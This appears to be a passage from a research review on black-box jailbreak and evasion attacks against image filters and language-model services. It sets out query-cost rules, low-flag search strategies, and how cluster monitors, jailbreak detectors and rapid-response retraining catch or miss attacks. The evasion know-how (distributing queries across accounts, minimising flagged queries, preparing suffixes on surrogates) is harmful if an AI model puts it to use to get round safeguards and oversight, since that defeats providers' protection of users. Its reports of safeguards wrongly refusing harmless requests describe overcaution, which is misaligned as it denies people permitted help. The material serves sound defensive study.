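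These searches could test up to 256,000 candidates on the target for each string, so a strict query limit would have stopped them. Much of the gain over pure transfer comes from the queries. Hayase and colleagues built a version that uses no surrogate and tries random swaps at the most promising position. On the 7B model, it outperformed standard greedy coordinate gradient by about 30%, even though that method used the model's gradients.

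On GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a commercial model from 2023, the hybrid attack produced 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. Part of this success came from the starting prompt, which repeated the desired string and was enough on its own for 28% of the strings. In a test on 20 strings with random starting prompts, only two attacks succeeded.

The attack also needed the probabilities of particular tokens, which OpenAI made harder to obtain in September 2023 and again in March 2024. After the second change, an attacker could still recover them by binary search, but this took many more queries. A company can therefore make an attacker's search longer by revealing less in each answer, even if it doesn't count queries.

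### Why an unaligned model can be a useful filter

The surrogate for GPT-3.5 was Mistral 7B, a base model not trained to refuse harmful requests. Hayase and colleagues call it unsuitable for pure transfer. A prompt optimized on such a model until the model produces the harmful string has never had to overcome a refusal, so it will probably fail on a target that refuses.

Filtering is easier because the surrogate only has to rank candidate prompts somewhat better than chance. A base model can do this because it has learned which text makes a given continuation more likely. Querying the target then shows which of the shortlisted prompts also get past its refusals.

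Suppose that one token swap in 1,000 brings the target closer to the harmful string. A random batch of 32 swaps then contains a useful one about 3% of the time. If filtering with the surrogate raises the share of useful swaps to one in 100, that figure rises to about 28%. The search then advances roughly nine times as fast, even though about 99 of every 100 swaps the surrogate selects are not useful.

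### The break-even rule

Suppose that a pure query attack needs q queries on average, that a transferred input succeeds with probability t, and that the search after a failed transfer needs r more queries. The hybrid always spends one query on the transfer attempt and continues only if it fails, so its average cost is

1 + (1 − t) · r

It beats the pure query attack when this is less than q. If the failed input is no better as a starting point than the original, r = q and the condition becomes

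1 + (1 − t) · q < q, which simplifies to t > 1/q

If an attack needs 1,000 queries, using one query to test a transferred example first lowers the expected total when the transfer rate is above 0.1%. Suya and colleagues measured 18,797 queries on ImageNet, which puts the threshold at about 0.005%. Even their best single surrogate had a transfer rate of only 0.2%, but that was high enough to justify the extra query.

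The assumption that r equals q is a little too generous, because photographs that transfer tend to be easy to attack. On CIFAR-10, attacks from scratch needed an average of 1,091 queries over all photographs and 1,632 over those that failed to transfer. The photographs that did transfer would have needed only about 780, so each direct transfer saves about 780 queries rather than 1,091. This raises the threshold from 0.09% to 0.13%, which makes little practical difference.

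By the same reasoning, another transfer attempt after a failure is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than 1/r. An attacker facing a search of 1,000 queries should keep sending new candidates until the next one's chance of success drops below 0.1%.

### When a detector stops the search

The rule changes when the attacker can't finish the search. Suppose a detector blocks all further attempts on an input after d queries, including the transferred one. Let s(m) be the chance that the search succeeds within m queries after a failed transfer. The hybrid's success rate is then

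t + (1 − t) · s(d − 1)

The table assumes that a pure query attack needs 1,000 queries on average and that an attack still needs 700 on average after a failed transfer. Strict monitoring stops the attacker after five queries. For simplicity, the table also assumes that every query in a search has the same chance of succeeding, so the chance of success within m queries after a failed transfer is s(m) = 1 − (1 − 1/700)^m. This overstates the chance of an early success, because a real search usually has to make progress first.

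| Case | Transfer alone | Queries alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 80%, strict monitoring | 80% | 0.5% | 80.1% |
| t = 2%, no monitoring | 2% | 100%, after 1,000 queries on average | 100%, after 687 queries on average |
| t = 2%, strict monitoring | 2% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

When t is high, the attacker still succeeds four times in five under strict monitoring. Without monitoring, the hybrid would succeed every time, after an average of 141 queries. When t is low, the detector reduces the hybrid's success rate much more, from 100% to 2.6%.

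Under strict monitoring, the four queries after a failed transfer add only 0.6 percentage points to the success rate. If a failed search ends in a ban, continuing is worthwhile only for an attacker who values a success more than about 174 times as much as avoiding a ban. An attacker who will accept any photograph would do better to use those four queries on four new photographs. If each has an independent 2% chance of success, at least one succeeds 7.8% of the time.

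The strongest image hybrids often need only a few queries, contrary to the assumption of a long search. BASES often succeeds on its first or second image, and GFCS has a median of four to six queries on two of its three targets. Blacklight, which needs only one matching image, detected most attacks in its tests within two to seven queries. Against these hybrids, a detector that reacts at the second query could stop many attacks that one reacting at the seventh would miss. The detector must also recognize two differently altered versions of a photograph as a match, which is harder when the attacker changes many pixel values by up to 16.

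### Flagged queries

A total query count treats every query as equally risky for the attacker. In content moderation, some are much riskier than others. Someone who wants to post a forbidden image may upload hundreds of harmless ones without consequences, but a few uploads that the filter recognizes as forbidden can end the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore write the cost of an attack as

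cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a query that the filter labels as bad.

Existing label-only attacks do poorly by this measure. In ImageNet tests that treated the original label as forbidden content, at least half of every attack's queries were flagged, and the share reached 84% for the Boundary Attack. RayS needed only 328 queries, but 244 of them were flagged. Such attacks work close to the decision boundary, where about half of all small changes land on the wrong side.

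The researchers reduced the number of flagged queries by changing how an attack locates the filter's decision boundary. If 1,000 small steps separate an image that passes the filter from the original forbidden image, binary search finds the boundary in about 10 queries, of which about five are flagged. An attacker who starts from the safe side and moves one step at a time needs up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Taking coarse steps first and then fine ones requires at most about 63 queries, of which two are flagged.

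On a commercial filter for sexual images, this approach cut flagged queries from 172 to 79 for changes of the same size, a median of 32 on the scale of 0 to 255. Changes that large are easy to see. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* argues that even a few hundred flagged queries would alert defenders.

 The same 2024 critique lists the likely responses: rate limits, block lists and review by a person.

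Unflagged queries also use up accounts when a platform limits daily posts. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the example of the social network X, where an account can make 2,400 posts a day but faces suspension after about 5 to 10 violations. If the limit is 10 violations and half of the queries are flagged, an attacker using an ordinary attack loses the account after about 20 posts. One of the attacks that draw few flags makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries use up 10 accounts, but the unflagged ones use up about 400 if the attacker opens a new account whenever the daily limit runs out.

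Salmani and colleagues therefore adapt the search to how much more of the attacker's resources a flagged query uses than an unflagged one. If it uses c times as much, their method divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c instead of in half, and tests the point nearer the safe side. On X, a flagged post uses up a tenth of an account and an unflagged one 1/2,400, so c would be about 240.

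A surrogate can reduce flagged queries further. When the goal is to get past a filter, a hybrid such as GFCS starts from a flagged image and stops as soon as one passes, so all its queries except the last are flagged. Its median on ResNet-50 is four queries, of which about three are flagged. The low-flag version of RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries for changes of roughly similar size, but it uses only the filter's decisions, while GFCS needs its scores.

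For an attacker who relies on transfer alone and will accept any image, each success costs an average of

(1 − t) / t flagged queries

With pure transfer, the expected number of flagged queries before a success is 49 at a transfer rate of 2% and 0.25 at 80%. The attack in the commercial test had 79 flagged queries, so pure transfer draws fewer flags once the transfer rate t exceeds 1/80, or 1.25%. That threshold is far higher than the break-even rate for total queries, but many of the measured transfer rates exceed it. Under a limit of 10 violations per account, an attacker with a 2% transfer rate would have only an 18% chance of succeeding even once before suspension. At 80%, the attacker could expect about 40 successes before suspension.

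## Evidence from monitoring of language model services

How many violations an attacker can get away with depends on what the provider notices. A language model provider can notice a jailbreak while the attacker is searching for it, if the search involves querying the service, and later when people use it. Preparing a suffix on a surrogate model hides the search, but every use of the suffix still passes through the service, and a suffix that many people share becomes easier to spot with each use.

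### Why text is harder to compare than images

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that image detectors can look for near-copies, but a monitor for language models has to compare meanings because attackers can reword a text freely. Monitors usually do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

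Honest users also often send similar requests. Thousands of students may ask for help with the same homework, so once the monitor finds a group of similar queries, it also has to classify the group as harmful or harmless. Because attackers can open many accounts, the monitor has to compare queries from all users.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines the related problem of whether a provider can tell from queries alone that a group of accounts is jointly copying its model. A monitor can detect simple attempts, but it cannot distinguish them from a customer benchmarking the model from ten accounts. If the copiers' queries follow the same distribution as ordinary traffic, no monitor that relies on queries alone can detect them. These limits matter for transfer attacks because a model trained on the target's answers can serve as a better surrogate.

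### What providers say they do

Microsoft describes a four-stage process for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure. Classifiers first detect harmful content in prompts and answers and rate its severity. A second system scores each customer's pattern of use. Frequent or severe violations raise the score, as do signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts. Next, a language model reviews a sample of the flagged material, and authorized employees may also review it when the automated result is too uncertain. If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. Some customers with confidential data can opt out of human review, though Microsoft says this may make detection less accurate.

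Anthropic combines classifiers with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which examines traffic after the model has answered. It sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests close to forbidden ones, and it widened this safety margin for Claude Fable 5. Customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A provider that discovers a new jailbreak can search stored traffic for earlier uses of it.

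Providers also group related conversations. Anthropic's Clio system clusters millions of conversations by several features and arranges them in a hierarchy for analysts to study. In a 2025 case, attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty victims and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic identified the misuse by linking evidence from separate sessions (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*).

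### Detecting the search

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that makes such links in real time. It works as follows:

1. A language model rates how suspicious each new request is, given the conversation so far.
2. The monitor computes an embedding and assigns the request to the closest cluster of earlier ones from all accounts. If no cluster is close enough, it starts a new one.
3. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has collected several moderately suspicious requests from other sessions, a second review compares them and decides whether to refuse.

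The monitor stays fast because it compares each request with clusters instead of with every stored conversation. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time.

The researchers tested the monitor on simulated cyberattacks whose steps were spread over many accounts and hidden among ordinary conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

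| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor with clusters | Ordinary monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | catches 81% to 87%, refuses 2.4% to 3.1% of ordinary conversations | catches 75%, refuses 2.7% |
| 100, strict limit on false alarms | catches 66%, refuses 1.5% | catches 55%, refuses 1.5% |
| 100, looser limit | catches 85%, refuses 4.3% | catches 85%, refuses 9.0% |

Clustering helps in every row, but even the lowest false alarm rate would mean refusing about 15,000 of every million ordinary conversations. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer on a real service than one in 100. Brown and colleagues also report that clustering's advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows.

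Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of this monitor against two automated jailbreak attacks that repeatedly adjust a prompt, using only whether the safeguard blocked it as feedback. Against a classifier that judges each query separately, the attacks got 77% and 80% of 35 harmful requests through. When the defense also monitored clusters of similar queries, the same unmodified attacks got 0% and 9% through. Their queries were so similar that they soon fell into a few clusters. After the monitor blocked those clusters, the attacker received only rejections and could no longer tell which changes helped.

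The monitor blocked 3.5% of ordinary queries, ten times the 0.35% blocked by the classifier alone, partly because it rejects every later query that falls into a blocked cluster, including harmless ones. Sabolić and colleagues suggest that better instructions for the model that reviews clusters could lower this rate. They also gave the defender no account information, which a real provider would have. However, the runs that measured attack success contained no ordinary traffic, so the monitor did not have to separate attack queries from ordinary ones.

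In the same study, preparation on a surrogate restored the attacks' success.

The number of queries still matters for detection. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) needed 660,000 and 800,000 queries to defeat two commercial safeguards with an automated attack, using accounts that were exempt from bans. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report that a transferred attack reached a 33% success rate on a test pipeline of safeguards with 40 queries. A cluster monitor could still group 40 attempts at the same request, but if a suffix works on the first attempt, the monitor has no repeated attempts to group until someone uses the suffix again.

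### Detecting reuse

Attackers tend to reuse attacks that work. Six members of Brown's team attacked the team's monitor for two months, sending more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user IDs. The monitor was designed for attacks split across accounts, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks because the attackers kept trying variants of the same jailbreaks under different IDs. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation increased flagging only at first.

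Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied reuse over a longer period in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They built most of the jailbreaks from 76 templates, taken from a website where users voted on what worked. For each day, they drew templates according to their popularity and added a different harmful request to each.

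A detector trained only on the first month gradually got worse as new jailbreaks became popular. Piet and colleagues therefore retrained it every week, using its own predictions on the previous week's prompts as labels. All rates below are for a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| Trained once, whole test period | 95.8% |
| Trained once, final month only | 94.5% |
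| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.7% |

Retraining without human labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector caught most new variants and could be retrained on them before they changed further. It also needed enough human-labeled data at the start. With one week of this data instead of a month, it caught only 97.3% of jailbreaks, even at a higher false alarm rate of 0.3%.

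The 99.7% figure mainly applies to hand-written jailbreaks that many people share. Drawing 3,000 prompts from 76 templates guarantees heavy repetition, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't try to avoid the detector. Jailbreaks also made up about one in six prompts in the study. If a real service received one jailbreak per 10,000 prompts, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms for every jailbreak caught.

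The retrained detector did much worse on machine-made suffixes, which it had not been trained on. Piet and colleagues made 24 suffixes with greedy coordinate gradient, the method behind the transfer attacks of Zou and colleagues, and combined each with 50 harmful requests. The detector caught only 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers.

A second method, active monitoring, caught 79%. It looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded:

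1. If the model's answer seems harmful, a language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
2. The monitor inserts ten other harmful requests into what remains and sends each version to a small test model.
3. If the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the prompt as a reusable jailbreak.

This test suits a transferred suffix because the monitor doesn't need to have seen the search that produced it or any earlier use. The defender can confirm that the suffix is a jailbreak because it works on many requests, which is also why an attacker can reuse it. However, the suffix has to work on the test model, so a provider worried about transfer would do better to run the test on the model it hosts, although this is more expensive.

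Active monitoring was less accurate on the hand-written jailbreaks, catching 95.9% of those that produced harmful answers, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using active monitoring to alert analysts, who can add new kinds of jailbreak to the detector's training data.

Even a weak detector will probably catch a popular suffix eventually. If it catches each successful use independently with probability d, the first catch takes 1/d uses on average, which is about seven for the retrained detector and between one and two for active monitoring. But uses of the same suffix aren't independent. Most of active monitoring's misses occurred because the language model failed to separate nonsensical text from the request, and it might make the same mistake every time it sees that suffix.

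### Blocking a jailbreak after its first sighting

Once a provider has found a jailbreak, it can train its safeguards to block others like it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how many examples this takes, using six kinds of jailbreak, such as encoded requests and conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic. A language model took one observed example of each kind and generated about 1,000 imitations with different harmful requests. The researchers then trained a classifier on these imitations and on harmless prompts.

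The classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For variants it hadn't seen, such as requests in Morse code instead of a letter-shifting cipher, it reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 15. Filters that search for telltale text patterns also worked well on attacks of the same kinds but lost more of their effect on variants. Such a filter could catch exact copies of a shared suffix, but perhaps not a new suffix made by the same method.

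None of the six kinds of jailbreak was a suffix from a gradient search, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on those. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the provider can recognize a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, so a quick response doesn't help against jailbreaks that go unnoticed.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates a small model that screens customers' prompts and answers in a working service. Staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customer reports, internal tests, papers and forums. To find new harmful topics, a separate system clusters prompts that differ in meaning from the training data and alerts staff when a cluster reaches 30 members. After staff confirm a problem, other models generate about 4,000 training examples and the company retrains the screening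 model.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data.

Among prompts that used role-play, the original screening model caught 97% of the harmful ones but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. The update cut the share of harmless prompts blocked to under 2% and left the share of harmful prompts caught almost unchanged. A company that can't tell a new jailbreak from ordinary use may block both, so a fast update can benefit honest users as much as it hinders attackers.

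Updates can also go wrong if the examples are false. Sangfor keeps a human check partly to make it harder for outsiders to corrupt the training data. *From static to adaptive* (2025) proposes a detector that stores the target model's internal representations of new attacks and compares later prompts with them. The detector holds new examples in a short-term memory, which it doesn't use for detection, until it has identified them as new attacks or high-quality examples.

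The benefit of a fast update depends on how often people use the jailbreak. Suppose an update arrives 20 hours after the first detection. If people use a shared suffix 120 times a day, they can use it about 100 more times before the update. An attacker who keeps a suffix private and uses it three times a day gets only two or three more uses, but may also go unnoticed for longer. At that rate, the attacker would take ten days to produce the 30 examples that Sangfor's staff collect before starting an update.

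*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies similar reasoning to dangerous projects. In its example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on any request might be able to use only a few answers in that time, because they have to do the rest of the project away from the model. Testers could work through their whole list of requests in one day, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are. So during tests, the developer also updates the safeguards once testers have received as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day.

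### What companies don't publish

The documents described here don't report how often providers flag jailbreak attempts, how many flags lead to a ban, or how many transferred jailbreaks succeed. Microsoft mentions a threshold for action but doesn't give it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a rare overall figure from Anthropic, that more than 95% of Fable sessions in early data never triggered the safeguard that hands a request to a less capable model. The remaining sessions include both attacks and false alarms, so the figure doesn't give the rate of either.

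Successful transfers would be hard to count even with full access to a provider's records. A jailbreak that every safeguard misses is not flagged. When a provider finds one, it may not be able to tell from the prompt alone whether the attacker prepared it on a surrogate, developed it by querying the service from other accounts, or copied it from a website.
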